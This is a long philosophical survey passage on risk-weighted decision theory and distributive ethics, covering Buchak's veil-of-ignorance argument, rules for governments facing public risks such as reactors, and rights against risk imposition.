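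Hecht and Jonker disagree less than they seem to, because they mostly discuss different people. Jonker calls someone vulnerable if a shock would push her below the poverty threshold, so she has something to protect. Hecht considers someone who is already below a threshold and wants to get above it. Someone who thinks the threshold itself is especially important could be cautious for the first person and daring for the second. Hecht and Jonker do conflict over people who are already below the threshold but could fall much further. If the ward's gamble offered an even chance of 60 or 20, its average would equal the safe 40, and the veto would require the guardian to play safe unless the chance of a decent life were a good enough reason to gamble. Jonker leaves open how to weigh such reasons.

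### Who decides what is reasonable?

The Risk Principle needs a limit to reasonable caution, and Buchak leaves its exact position for further work. Formally, if $R$ is the set of reasonable risk functions, the default is

$$r'(p) = \min_{r \in R} r(p)$$

so the chooser gives each chance of doing better the lowest weight that any reasonable person would give it. One person may be especially dismissive of long shots while another worries more about small chances of disaster. The default then combines the caution of both and is stricter overall than either of them. Buchak tentatively assumes that the result is still a convex risk function, but the minimum of several convex functions need not be convex.

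Extreme cases are easy to classify. In Buchak's example, someone values success as a musician at 10, success as a lawyer at 1 and failure in either career at 0, and is 99% sure to succeed in law. It would be unreasonable for her to choose law if she had a 98% chance of succeeding in music, or to choose music if she had a 0.1% chance. Between these extremes, a risk-neutral person prefers music above a chance of just under 10%, while someone with $r(p) = p^{2.5}$ prefers it only above about 39%. People who agree about the extreme cases can easily disagree about whether someone who still chooses law at 50% is unreasonable or just very careful.

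For the shoulder this hardly matters, because at even odds ice is the better choice whenever the better outcome gets a weight below 0.4. It matters much more when caution requires a large sacrifice. To avoid a 1% chance of losing 100 units, a neutral chooser would accept a sure loss of up to 1 unit, and one with $r(p) = p^{2.5}$ would accept about 2.5. If reasonable caution extended to $r(p) = p^5$, the figure would be about 4.9. For small chances of disaster, doubling the exponent roughly doubles what the chooser must be willing to give up on other people's behalf.

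If each chooser decides for herself which attitudes to risk are reasonable, her own attitude is likely to influence her decision. If the decision is based on a survey, someone still has to say how rare an attitude must be to count as unreasonable, and Buchak doesn't think a majority can settle which attitudes are reasonable. Philosophical argument may work better, but so far it has mainly ruled out extreme attitudes.

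The nearest thing to evidence for Buchak's figure of five comes from the health economist Erik Nord, whose subjects gave the worst-off patients roughly five times as much weight as the best-off when judging how to distribute health benefits. But they were judging inequality between people, and they were much less cautious about risks to themselves. Buchak counts the match in favour of the Risk Principle, because the principle is also a premise in a veil-of-ignorance argument for giving priority to the worse-off. But if views about inequality help set the limit of reasonable caution, that argument can't provide independent support for those views.

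## Buchak's argument from choice behind a veil of ignorance

In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak extends the rule for treating one stranger, the man with the sore shoulder, to a whole society. She uses the veil of ignorance, an imagined choice of social arrangements by people who don't know which member of society they will be. Because they can't favour themselves, even their self-interested preferences may show which arrangement is fair. But someone who doesn't know whether she will be a surgeon or a cleaner faces a gamble, and her preference depends partly on her attitude to risk. Anyone who argues from behind the veil therefore has to decide which attitude the chooser should have.

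### Opposite rules from similar set-ups

The idea goes back at least to 1945, when the economist William Vickrey imagined someone choosing an economy with "an equal chance of landing in the shoes of each member of it", in words that De Coninck and Van De Putte quote in *Original position arguments*. Another economist, John Harsanyi, built a theory of morality on it in the 1950s. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, explains the theory with a rich man who prefers capitalism because under socialism he would be a minor official. That is only a personal preference. He would be making a moral judgement if he chose as though he had the same chance, 1/*n*, of taking the place of each of the *n* members of society. If he also maximises expected utility, each system is worth

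$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i$$

to him, which is simply the average utility of its members. Harsanyi concludes that the better society is the one with the higher average, a view known as average utilitarianism. The utilities in the formula are other people's. The chooser has to imagine having each person's tastes as well as that person's circumstances, just as someone judging a dormitory menu full of fish should consider how much the students like fish.

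The philosopher John Rawls uses a similar set-up in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), calling it the original position. But Rawls denies the people in it any information about likelihoods, so they "have no basis for probability calculations" (quoted by Chung (2022) in *When utilitarianism dominates justice as fairness*). Rawls thinks they would use maximin, which means choosing the arrangement whose worst position is best. In his view, maximin also suits them because they care little about gains above the minimum they can guarantee, and the alternatives could leave them far below it. The result is his difference principle, which permits social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst off as much as possible. Rawls measures how well people do by their share of "primary goods" such as rights, opportunities, income and wealth.

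Harsanyi considers maximin irrational. Suppose a New Yorker has to choose between a dull, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago, which she would have to take a flight to reach. If she takes the Chicago job, the worst possible result is death in a plane crash, so maximin requires her to stay in New York however safe the flight is. Harsanyi also doubts that people behind the veil can do without probabilities, since anyone who uses maximin acts as if she were almost certain to be the worst-off person. Rawls had argued that a maximin choice would be easier to justify to one's descendants. Harsanyi replies that most descendants could complain that their ancestor had given the worst off too much, for instance if they themselves went without a life-saving drug as a result.

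### The five premises and a worked example

Buchak keeps Harsanyi's equal chances but rejects both his decision rule and Rawls's. Her argument has five premises:

1. People in the original position all assign the same utility to living a given member's life.
2. They consider themselves equally likely to be any member of society.
3. They maximise risk-weighted expected utility.
4. We should give them the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk.
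5. What they prefer settles how we ought to distribute benefits.

The conclusion is a form of weighted-rank utilitarianism. To apply this rule, we order the groups in a society from worst off to best off, start with the utility of the worst-off group, and add each step up multiplied by a weight that depends on how many people enjoy it:

$$W = u_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{n} I(s_i)\,(u_i - u_{i-1})$$

Here $s_i$ is the share of the population in group $i$ or a better-off group, and $I$ is the importance function, which turns that share into a weight. The formula is the REU formula with population shares in place of chances. Buchak concludes that $I$ should equal $r'$, the cautious default she uses for strangers.

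Suppose a policy leaves 20% of people at utility 1, 50% at 4, 29% at 6 and 1% at 7. These are the numbers from the start-up gamble in the first section, now applied to different people's lives. The average is again 4.01, and with $I(p) = p^2$ the weighted-rank value is about 3.10. For example, 80% of people are at least 3 units above the minimum, so those 3 units get a weight of $0.8^2 = 0.64$.

| Rule | Value of the policy | Equal societies that rank higher |
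|---|---|---|
| Average utilitarianism | 4.01 | everyone above 4.01 |
| Weighted-rank, $I(p) = p^2$ | 3.10 | everyone above 3.10 |
| Maximin | 1 | everyone above 1 |

Buchak compares the policy with one that puts everyone at 4, which has a slightly lower average but a higher weighted-rank value. A society with 3.5 for everyone would also rank higher than the policy, although its average is about an eighth lower. A society with 3 for everyone would not rank higher, though a follower of maximin would prefer it. These rankings depend on how cautious the function is. With $I(p) = p^{2.5}$, which Buchak uses in her climate essay, the policy has a value of only about 2.82, so even 3 for everyone would rank higher.

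With $I(p) = p^2$, the bottom 20% receive 36% of the total weight and the 29% at utility 6 receive about 9%. Someone in the bottom group therefore counts nearly six times as much as someone at utility 6, so a benefit should go to the better-off person only if they would gain more than about six times as much from it.

This lets Buchak avoid Harsanyi's most uncomfortable counterexamples to the difference principle. In one, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. The first is otherwise healthy, and the second has terminal cancer and would live only a few months longer even with the drug. Harsanyi argues that the difference principle requires giving the drug to the cancer patient, who is less fortunate. A weighted-rank utilitarian can give it to the healthy patient, because he would gain much more.

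### Priority for the worse off without a concern for equality

Buchak calls her view relative prioritarianism. Ordinary prioritarians, following Derek Parfit, think that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is in absolute terms. Buchak thinks it matters more the worse off the recipient is compared with others in the society. If everyone in the example gained 10 units, an ordinary prioritarian would usually see less reason to favour the bottom group, but Buchak's weights would stay the same.

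This makes the view look egalitarian, since how much one person's gain matters depends on how well off other people are. With $I(p) = p^2$, the value of a society equals its average utility multiplied by one minus its Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality that is zero when everyone is equally well off. In the example the coefficient is about 0.23, so the value is 4.01 × 0.77, again about 3.1. So someone could read the rule as a penalty for inequality.

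Buchak rejects that reading. In her view, all that matters is how well individual lives go, and the claims of people who do worse than others weigh more. She adds in *Relative Priority* that neither inequality nor being worse off than others is bad in itself. Similarly, a cautious gambler on her account gives more weight to worse outcomes but doesn't care about risk for its own sake. Anyone who shares Stefánsson and Bradley's doubts about that account of caution will probably have the same doubts here. If caution is a desire about how chances are spread over outcomes, its social counterpart seems to be a desire about how welfare is spread over people, which is what egalitarians have.

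### Why should the veil tell us anything about morality?

Buchak has two ways to defend premise 5. One follows Harsanyi in treating preferences formed under suitable conditions as moral judgements. People behind the veil must not know who they are and must think themselves equally likely to be anyone. They must also set aside their concern for each other, because if Alice is happier when Bob does well and we count this as part of her utility, Bob's interests get too much weight. Buchak includes this condition to find out what each person can fairly claim before anyone gives up a claim for someone else, not because she thinks people should be selfish.

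Buchak adds the cautious attitude to these conditions and gives two possible reasons. Fairness may require us to balance different people's interests the way we balance the possible interests of one stranger. Or the cautious attitude, like Alice's lack of concern for Bob, may fix what people can claim at the start and leave them free to gamble with their own shares later. Either way, we can tell each citizen that she would have chosen this distribution if she hadn't known her position or her actual attitude to risk.

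A bold citizen might not accept this. The veil hides her position because knowing it would tempt her to favour herself. But she isn't favouring herself if she prefers the riskier society when she could turn out to be anyone in it. Buchak needs a different reason to exclude her boldness, and it has to come from the rule about choosing for strangers.

Her other defence starts from the claim that we owe a justification to any citizen who has what Buchak calls a disappointment, meaning that she would have done better under another arrangement. As with the sore shoulder, the justification must be stronger for people who end up worse off. Rawls thought it an extreme psychological demand to ask the least advantaged to accept less so that others can have still more. Buchak agrees but thinks we owe the better off a justification too. They could easily accept losing 10 units so that the worse off gain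 20, and fairly easily accept losing 20 so that the worse off gain 10. They may not be able to accept losing 2,000 so that the worse off gain 10, though maximin would require it.

This defence seems more persuasive, but it makes the veil less important. Once we accept that we owe the worse off a stronger justification, we already have a reason to give them priority. The veil then mainly helps us decide how much priority to give them, by matching it to the caution we owe a stranger.

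### Equal chances and the size of social classes

Rawls rejects premise 1 because he doubts that people behind the veil can compare lives lived by very different standards. Harsanyi answers that we make such comparisons, often reliably, whenever we decide which friend needs our time more. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, accepts premise 1 because it becomes trivial if everyone measures advantage in primary goods, as Rawls does. He objects to premise 2 instead.

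A chooser with an equal chance of being anyone can work out how likely she is to belong to a class only if she knows how large the class will be. Its size depends on which principle her society adopts. To evaluate average utilitarianism, she would have to predict which jobs people would take, what wages would attract them, and how much satisfaction they would get from their pay and from comparing it with their neighbours'. Weithman conjectures that nobody could know all this, even with detailed knowledge of the society's history and economy, though he admits that he can't prove it.

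Buchak (2023) had anticipated the problem in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*. Suppose we discovered laws of human behaviour which implied that a certain arrangement always puts 60% of people in the upper class. Buchak sees no reason to hide this from people behind the veil, because it wouldn't tempt them to favour themselves. If class sizes don't matter morally, the decision rule should ignore them.

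Weithman replies that the veil must ensure more than impartiality. Principles for a society's basic institutions should apply to people simply as free and equal persons. If the choosers rely on facts about one society, they take those facts for granted, including unjust ones such as employers' excessive power over wages. The principles they choose then can't be used to criticize those facts.

This is a serious objection to using Buchak's rule to answer Rawls's question of how to choose principles for basic institutions. It seems less damaging if we use the veil only to compare distributions. Someone can compare the society in the example with one where everyone has 4 without predicting anything, because the class sizes are part of the description. The ranking would also apply to every society. Weithman himself allows that Buchak's approach may suit narrower questions, such as how to distribute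 scarce medical resources.

Chung is more optimistic about what people behind the veil could predict. He lets them use general economic knowledge to model how workers would respond to each principle. In his model, when people's productive abilities differ enough, everyone is better off under utilitarianism than under Rawls's principles. People behind the veil could then choose utilitarianism whatever their attitude to risk. But where some people gain and others lose, they would still need an attitude to risk to choose between the principles.

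### Gambling and unknown probabilities

Rawls also objected that Harsanyi der/ives utilities from people's choices among gambles, so they reflect people's attitudes to gambling, which have no moral significance. Harsanyi replied that these utilities show how much people want things. If someone pays $5 for a 1-in-1,000 chance of $1,000, Harsanyi infers that she values the $1,000 at least a thousand times as much as the $5.

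Premise 3 undermines that inference. A person who values every dollar equally but has the risk function $r(p) = \sqrt{p}$ would pay up to about $32 for the same ticket, so her purchase may only show that she likes long shots. Rawls's question then arises again, because it isn't obvious why a liking for long shots should affect how society distributes anything. Buchak can answer that it has no effect, since premise 4 replaces everyone's actual attitude with the cautious default.

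Stefánsson (2019), in *Ambiguity Aversion behind the Veil of Ignorance*, argues that premise 4 requires a further kind of caution. Suppose you win $10 if a coin lands heads. One coin is fair, and the other has either two heads or two tails, but you don't know which. You have no more reason to expect heads than tails from either coin, yet many people would pay more to bet on the fair one. This preference for known probabilities is called ambiguity aversion. Stefánsson regards it as a form of risk aversion, because the chance of winning is 50% with the fair coin but either 0% or 100% with the other. Many apparently reasonable people have this preference, so if the choosers must be as cautious as any reasonable person, they should have it too.

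REU can't represent ambiguity aversion, so Stefánsson uses the theory he developed with Bradley, in which people can care about chances themselves. With that theory, the argument from the veil supports a form of egalitarianism instead of Buchak's rule. In this form of egalitarianism, how much a good life adds to the value of a society can depend on how well off everyone else is.

Buchak could reply that a dislike of unknown probabilities wouldn't affect her choosers, because premise 2 gives them equal chances as a way of treating everyone equally. That doesn't fully answer Stefánsson, because his result requires only that the choosers care about chances in themselves, and they could do so even when they know the chances. In her 2023 paper, Buchak argues more generally that caution about risk is a better foundation for the difference principle than ambiguity aversion, because it picks out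 the right ethical facts.

Stefánsson allows several responses to his result, including rejecting ambiguity aversion as irrational or no longer using the veil as a guide to distribution. He also suggests that the argument may be too sensitive to small modelling choices to settle which view of distribution is right. De Coninck and Van De Putte describe a milder view in the literature, that such arguments help people clarify their intuitions about fair procedures even if they don't single out one principle.

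### Does the cautious premise already contain the conclusion?

Buchak's conclusion gives extra weight to the worse off only because of premise 4. If we replace the cautious attitude in that premise with a neutral one, the same argument leads to average utilitarianism, and if we make the attitude as cautious as possible, it leads to maximin. A critic can therefore say that Buchak has assumed what she set out to prove.

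Buchak accepts that the premise is a moral one but points out that it differs a good deal from the conclusion. The premise concerns how to treat one person whose preferences we don't know, and someone could agree to put ice on a stranger's shoulder without having any view about taxation. This seems a fair reply, since the argument's value depends on whether we have better reasons to believe the premise than we already had to believe the conclusion. The shoulder example supports some caution, but it hardly settles how much. Buchak acknowledges that a less cautious default would give the worse off less priority.

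The harder step is from one person to many. John Quiggin, whose work REU builds on, considered a similar argument in 1993 and saw no reason to use the same weights for personal gambles and social choices. Buchak thinks this was because he took the weights to be mistaken beliefs about probabilities. Weithman notes that Buchak, like the utilitarians Rawls criticized, extends a principle of individual choice to society by equating people's attitude to risk within a life with the priority that different social positions should have. Rawls objected that the utilitarians' extension ignored the distinction between persons. If the man with the sore shoulder gets heat and it goes badly, he at least had a chance of relief himself, whereas in the example society the people at utility 1 bear the losses while others enjoy the gains. Nebel's *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* raises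 a separate problem. When a policy's results are uncertain, the argument can favour options that everyone affected would reject.

Buchak replies that her view does distinguish between persons, because individuals may depart from the default in their own lives, but society may not when it distributes benefits among them. She describes distributive ethics as "rational prudence on behalf of a stranger whose preferences you don't know". Her view would explain why Nord's subjects were less cautious about risks to themselves than about inequality, a pattern Otsuka and Voorhoeve call "the shift".

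But the reply only explains why society shouldn't give the worse off *less* weight than the cautious default, and leaves open whether it should give them more. A cautious person who gambles can hope to enjoy the gains, whereas someone at the bottom of an actual society may never have had any chance of them. She could accept everything Buchak says about strangers and still ask for greater priority than even the most cautious reasonable gambler would give to his own worst outcome.

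## Average attitudes and risk neutrality as rules for governments

Buchak designed her cautious default for choosers who don't know the attitudes of the people affected. Governments can usually find out roughly how cautious their citizens are by surveying them. Their attitudes will differ, but a decision to approve a nuclear reactor affects them all. A government could take everyone's attitude into account by acting on an average, or it could ignore these attitudes and be risk-neutral, as economists have often advised.

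### Averaging a population's attitudes

In *Contractualism and risk preferences* (2020), Tobey Scharding proposes using people's average risk preference to repair contractualism, the view that an act is permitted if it follows principles that no one could reasonably reject. Some contractualists set a threshold for the risks that people may impose on each other. Scharding objects that people differ in how much risk they accept, so some could reasonably reject a threshold that ignores these differences. Scharding's rule permits a public risk only if its ratio of harm to benefit is below the population's average risk preference.

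In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew instead averages risk functions and applies the result to the future of humanity. He starts with eight climbers roped together on a mountain. Their leader must decide, before she can consult the others, whether to attempt a section where a fall would drag everyone down and badly injure them. The climbers agree on how good and how likely each outcome is, but five would go on and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, which suggests that cautious people should get more weight than their numbers alone would give them.

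But he doesn't think that the most cautious person should always get her way. A government may build nuclear power stations even though a few reasonable people think that the dangers outweigh the benefits. He also objects to Buchak's Risk Principle because it forbids a gamble on an acquaintance's behalf even if there is only a one-in-a-million chance that he would refuse it. Pettigrew suggests giving the group a risk function that is a weighted average of its members' functions:

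$$R_G = \lambda_1 R_1 + \dots + \lambda_n R_n$$

The weights $\lambda_i$ sum to 1 and are larger for more cautious people, though Pettigrew doesn't say how much larger. If everyone values the outcomes alike, the group's REU score for an option is the average of the members' own scores, using the same weights. Someone who thinks a project is terrible therefore affects the result more than someone who thinks it is barely worthwhile. Pettigrew limits the rule to decisions that could harm someone. For example, a bold traveller does nothing wrong by booking a holiday that will be either good or wonderful, even though his cautious companion would prefer one that is sure to be very good.

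To compare the two rules, suppose that a reactor would give everyone in a country the same benefit but has a 1% chance of an accident that would cost everyone 100 units of welfare. The expected harm is 1 unit each. The country has three groups:

| Group | Share of population | Risk function | Smallest benefit they would accept | Highest ratio of expected harm to benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 20% | $p^{2.5}$ | 2.5 | 0.4 |
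| Mildly cautious | 50% | $p^{1.25}$ | 1.25 | 0.8 |
| Bold | 30% | $p^{0.5}$ | 0.5 | 2 |

If we take the last column as each person's risk preference, the average is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.08. Scharding's rule then permits any reactor that gives everyone more than about 0.93 units. If Pettigrew's rule gives a cautious person three times the weight of a bold one, and a mildly cautious person twice the weight of a bold one, the group requires a benefit of about 1.5 units.

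| Benefit of the reactor | Scharding's rule | Pettigrew's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | permits it, against the wishes of the cautious (20%) | permits it, against the wishes of the cautious (20%) |
| 1.4 | permits it, against the wishes of the cautious (20%) | forbids it, against the wishes of everyone else (80%) |
| 1.1 | permits it, against the wishes of the cautious and mildly cautious (70%) | forbids it, against the wishes of the bold (30%) |

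So an average can override a majority as well as a minority. It does so in Scharding's case because the bold group pulls the average up, as a few very rich people raise average income. The rule would even permit a reactor worth 0.95 units, which a risk-neutral government would reject. The effect would be smaller in a country with fewer bold people, and Pettigrew cites evidence that most people are risk-averse.

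The result also depends on how we measure risk preferences. We could just as well ask how much benefit people demand for each unit of expected harm. The answers are 2.5, 1.25 and 0.5, and their average is about 1.28, so the government would have to reject the reactor worth 1.1 units. The attitudes are the same on both scales, so anyone who wants to average them needs a reason to prefer one scale to the other. Pettigrew's rule has a similar weakness, because its result depends on the weights. With equal weights, the group would require only about 1.27 units, and the reactor worth 1.4 would go ahead.

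### Why should a cautious minority accept an average?

The cautious fifth of the population can raise Scharding's objection against Scharding's own rule. If people could reasonably reject a threshold because it ignores their caution, perhaps they could also reject one that takes their caution into account but still exposes them to the risk.

Pettigrew's *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023), a reply to Mogensen, contains a possible answer. Suppose someone is choosing for Asa and Bea between a certain 2 units of total welfare and a gamble that yields 5 units if the stock market rises and nothing otherwise. Asa thinks a rise is 50% likely and prefers the gamble, while Bea thinks it is 25% likely and prefers the certain 2. They have the same evidence, and Pettigrew assumes both estimates are reasonable. A utilitarian chooser aims to maximise total welfare, but that aim doesn't determine which probability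 to use. Pettigrew suggests using one that the chooser can justify to both Asa and Bea, such as a compromise between their estimates.

He treats attitudes to risk the same way. A government has to use some attitude, and it owes each citizen a justification primarily for that attitude, rather than for each decision based on it. He accepts that this method may sometimes lead a government to override even a unanimous preference.

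This gives the cautious minority a fairly good reason to accept the reactor worth 2 units. The government can't avoid overriding someone. Judged by each group's own attitude to risk, the cautious lose about half a unit, while the mildly cautious gain about three quarters of a unit and the bold about one and a half. Letting the cautious veto the project would in effect give the other 80% no say.

The reason seems weaker if the accident would kill people. When a government follows an average attitude against the wishes of cautious citizens, it exposes them to a danger they would have refused, whereas bold citizens who are overridden only miss a benefit. Pettigrew's extra weight for caution reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A citizen could still die in an accident she would have paid to avoid, and taking her attitude into account may do little to make up for that.

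### How spreading a risk can make it negligible

A risk-neutral government would not have to measure anyone's attitude to risk. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind gave the best-known argument for risk neutrality in 1970. They argued that when the public bears the risks of an investment, "the government should ignore uncertainty in evaluating public investments" (quoted in Gardner 1979, *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy*). Baumstark and Gollier write in *The relevance and the limits of the Arrow-Lind Theorem* that the result has played a crucial role in how governments around the world evaluate policies, but has also been extremely controversial.

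Suppose that a dam has an even chance of returning $100 million more than expected or $100 million less. If a million taxpayers share the result equally, each faces a gamble of $100 either way. A taxpayer's *risk premium* is the most she would pay to receive the average for certain instead. In expected utility theory, the premium for a small gamble is roughly half its variance multiplied by a number $a$ that measures how sharply her utility function curves. If the whole project has variance $\sigma^2$ and $n$ people share it, each person's part has variance $\sigma^2/n^2$. The premiums are therefore:

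$$\text{each person: } \frac{a\sigma^2}{2n^2} \qquad\qquad \text{everyone together: } n \times \frac{a\sigma^2}{2n^2} = \frac{a\sigma^2}{2n}$$

A taxpayer with an income of $50,000 and a logarithmic utility function has $a = 1/50{,}000$, so her premium is 10 cents and the total for a million taxpayers is $100,000. With ten million taxpayers, each premium falls to a tenth of a cent and the total to $10,000. As the population grows, the total shrinks towards zero, so the government can judge the dam by its average return alone.

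The calculation relies on a special feature of expected utility theory. A smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch, so a person with a curved utility function is nearly neutral about small gambles. A risk function doesn't flatten out like this. Someone who values every dollar equally but has $r(p) = p^{2.5}$ finds an even chance of winning or losing $100 as bad as a certain loss of about $65, and the same gamble with $10 as bad as a certain loss of about $6.50. If all taxpayers were like this, the dam's risk would cost them about $65 million in total, however many of them shared it. This assumes that their incomes are otherwise certain. If a person's income already varies a lot, a small independent gamble hardly changes her overall prospects, and the cost to her again shrinks with the square of $n$.

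Arrow and Lind's result mainly requires that a project's return be independent of people's other income, and that each person's share of that return become negligible as the population grows. Foldes and Rees (1977), in *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem*, give a shorter proof and argue that these conditions seldom hold. Investments in infrastructure and basic industries tend to do well when the whole economy does well, so they pay least when people most need the money. An electricity grid has to grow with the population, so adding people doesn't shrink each person's share of the risk. The benefit of a pure public good isn't divided at all, because everyone enjoys it in full.

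Taxes make independence harder to achieve. If the government uses a project's returns to cut the income tax rate, a person's gain depends on her income relative to other people's, which also affects what she would have earned without the project. Foldes and Rees find that, apart from some unappealing special cases, the proof works only if the project's income is untaxed and the government uses none of it for other spending.

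A risk that everyone will die meets neither condition. The disaster would wipe out national income by killing the people who earn it, so the loss is far from independent of the economy. The loss also can't be shared out, because each person loses her life however many others die. If each of $n$ people would give up 2.5 units of welfare to avoid the risk, together they would give up $2.5n$ units, a total that grows with the population.

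Less extreme risks can meet one condition and fail the other. Taxpayers can share the cost of a failed bank rescue, but they will probably have to pay it during a recession. A dam collapse that drowns a village may barely affect the national economy, and taxpayers can compensate the survivors, but they can't share the harm to those who died.

### Adding up many independent risks

Arrow and Lind stressed that their result came from spreading one investment's risk over many people, not from the government pooling many investments. Zhao, by contrast, bases a moral argument for risk neutrality on pooling.

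He imagines an official facing a disease that has infected 1,000 people. One response has a 50% chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves no one, while the other is certain to save 400. Many people would choose the safe response. But suppose 100 cities face the same choice and their results are independent. If they all choose the risky response, they will save 50,000 people on average, compared with 40,000 if they all choose the safe one. The chance that the risky policy saves no more people than the safe one is only 2.8%.

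Even very cautious people should prefer the risky policy for all 100 cities. Someone with $r(p) = p^{2.5}$ who cares about the number of lives saved values the risky response in a single city at only about 177 lives, so she would choose the safe response there. But she values the risky policy for all 100 cities at about 46,000 lives, well above the safe policy's 40,000. This happens because the average total grows in proportion to the number of decisions, while the typical deviation from it grows only with the square root of that number.

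Zhao adapts a theorem by the economist Stephen Ross to argue that, over a long series of choices, nearly everyone would prefer to take the option with the higher average value every time, even if the choices differ from one another. The argument requires that the risks be independent, that the chooser not be extraordinarily cautious, and that no single choice have stakes large enough to outweigh all the others.

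Zhao offers two reasons why even an official who faces only one of these choices should care about the whole series. The first is that people should stick to the plan they prefer for their lives as a whole, because someone who plays safe on every occasion ends up with a series of choices she likes less. The second is that everyone should follow the rule that would give the best prospects if everyone followed it. An official who wants other cities to take the risk but plays safe in her own makes an exception for herself without any special reason. Zhao concedes that the first reason fails for someone near the end of her life, who has too few decisions left for the risks to average out. This matters less for a government, which will go on making decisions and can require its departments to follow a common policy.

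The patients' own interests also support Zhao in this case. If chance decides which 400 people the safe response saves, each patient has a 40% chance of surviving with the safe response and a 50% chance with the risky one. A patient who cares only about her own survival prefers the risky response, however cautious she is. The official can still dislike the risk of losing all 1,000, but can't justify the safe response by saying that the patients would want it.

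The best reply to Zhao is that his conditions rule out many of the decisions where caution matters most. Pooling works because successes elsewhere make up for a failure, but a national disaster may be too large for any number of successes to offset. It may also end the series, so that the gambles that would have made up for it never take place. Repeating the gamble makes disaster more likely. If a government takes an independent 1% risk of destroying the country on 100 occasions, the chance that the country is destroyed is about 63%.

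Zhao accepts that his argument doesn't apply when one decision's stakes far outweigh those of the rest. He also excludes choices that would violate moral constraints, including constraints against actively imposing a risk of harm on people. His argument therefore gives a health ministry a strong reason to be risk-neutral when it chooses among vaccination programmes, but it is little help to an official deciding whether to approve a technology that could kill everyone.

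### A small chance of national disaster

Suppose that such a technology has a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing the whole population, which would cost each person 40 years of life on average. If it doesn't, it will lengthen everyone's life by some number of days. With the same three groups and the same weights as in the reactor example, an official would need at least the following benefit to approve it:

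| Rule | Extra life needed for each person |
|---|---|
| Scharding's average | 13.5 days |
| Risk neutrality | 14.6 days |
| Pettigrew's weighted average | 22 days |
| Most cautious reasonable attitude, taken as $p^{2.5}$ | 36.5 days |

An official who uses the neutral figure can't rely on Arrow and Lind or on Zhao, since this risk doesn't meet the conditions of either argument. She would have to argue directly that a day of life should count the same whether it is lost in a disaster or gained without one, which cautious citizens dispute. Scharding's average gives a slightly lower figure only because this population has a large bold minority, and she would have to explain to the other 70% why that minority should have so much influence. Pettigrew's figure is easier to defend to the 70%, but she would have to choose the weights herself.

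The most demanding of these rules requires less than three times as much benefit as the least demanding. For a technology without a track record, the official may not know whether the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100, and using the higher chance would raise every figure in the table about tenfold.

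## Consent and reciprocity as conditions for imposing risk

The rules just compared disagree only about how large a benefit would justify a technology that might kill everyone. Some philosophers think we should first ask whether anyone may impose that risk, because a large benefit doesn't by itself give anyone the right to endanger other people. For example, a surgeon may not operate on a competent patient who refuses, however good the odds, and the patient doesn't have to show that her caution is reasonable.

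### Why a right against risk seems to forbid driving

Suppose A puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at B, who is asleep, and pulls the trigger. The gun doesn't fire, and B never finds out. Martin Smith's *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition* (2024) takes this kind of case from Judith Jarvis Thomson. A hasn't harmed B, yet he seems to have violated B's rights. No amount of enjoyment could justify what he did, a bystander could have used force to stop him, and the state could punish him. The natural explanation is that people have a right not to be exposed to a risk of harm by others.

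Almost everything people do exposes someone to risk. When A makes toast, there is a chance, perhaps one in billions, that he will start a fire and kill B next door. If A needed B's permission for every such risk, he could do very little. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson 2004) describes what would happen if everyone had to give actual consent. Each resident of a town could veto anyone else's driving there, and the drivers could veto her coal fire because of its smoke. The result would be "a society of stalemates". Philosophers call this the paralysis problem. Such paralysis would frustrate the people who want to act, so *Risk and Rights* (Steigleder 2012) builds a theory on their rights as well as the rights of the people they endanger.

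Robert Nozick gave the problem its best-known form in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a defence of natural rights and a minimal state. He asked how small the probability of violating someone's rights must be for an action to be permissible. We permit mines and railways, but we prohibit forcing someone to play Russian roulette, even if the gun has one bullet and so many empty chambers that the game is no more dangerous to the player than mines and railways are to passers-by.

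Forbidding only acts whose expected harm (the probability of a harm multiplied by its size) exceeds some limit would still rule out risks nearly as small as those from using a toaster. Natural-rights theorists hold that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, so they could hardly set the limit higher than a penny. For someone who would pay $10 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of death, a one-in-a-billion chance is as bad as losing a penny.

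In *The Realm of Rights*, Thomson (1990) considers a right against all risks and a right against high risks only, and relies on neither. She imagines a man who clears his land by throwing a log onto the highway, where a neighbour walking to work sees it in time to avoid it. A right against all risks raises the question of whether the man, if he infringed the neighbour's rights, also infringed those of someone in Hong Kong who might have changed his plans, flown in and tripped over the log. Limiting the right to high risks doesn't help much, because the neighbour might have suffered a bruise, a broken arm or a broken neck, each with its own probability, so there is no single harm whose risk we could call high or low.

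Thomson concludes that playing Russian roulette on someone is wrong simply because it imposes a high risk that nothing in the circumstances justifies. This explanation doesn't need to mention the victim's rights. It therefore avoids forbidding almost every action, but it gives little guidance about what would justify a risk.

### Thresholds, compensation and what normally happens

Many defenders of a right against risk would limit it to risks above a threshold. Smith shows how someone could get around any such limit. Suppose the limit is a one in 500,000 chance of death, and A picks a revolver at random from 100,000 six-chambered ones, only one of which holds a bullet. If A aims it at B and pulls the trigger, B's chance of dying is one in 600,000, so A doesn't violate the right, though any bystander would still want to stop him.

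Thresholds also create an incentive to spread a risk over more people. In an example Smith takes from David McCarthy, a man can secretly dump a toxic chemical in a pond or a river. Dumping it in the pond would give the one neighbour who shares the pond a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm, while dumping it in the river would give each of a million people downstream a one-in-a-million chance. If the threshold lies between these figures, only dumping in the pond violates anyone's rights, although dumping in the river has about a 63% chance of harming someone. Dennis McKerlie (1986), in *Rights and Risk*, thought rights theorists could answer Nozick, but that cases like this would force them to give rights to whole groups.

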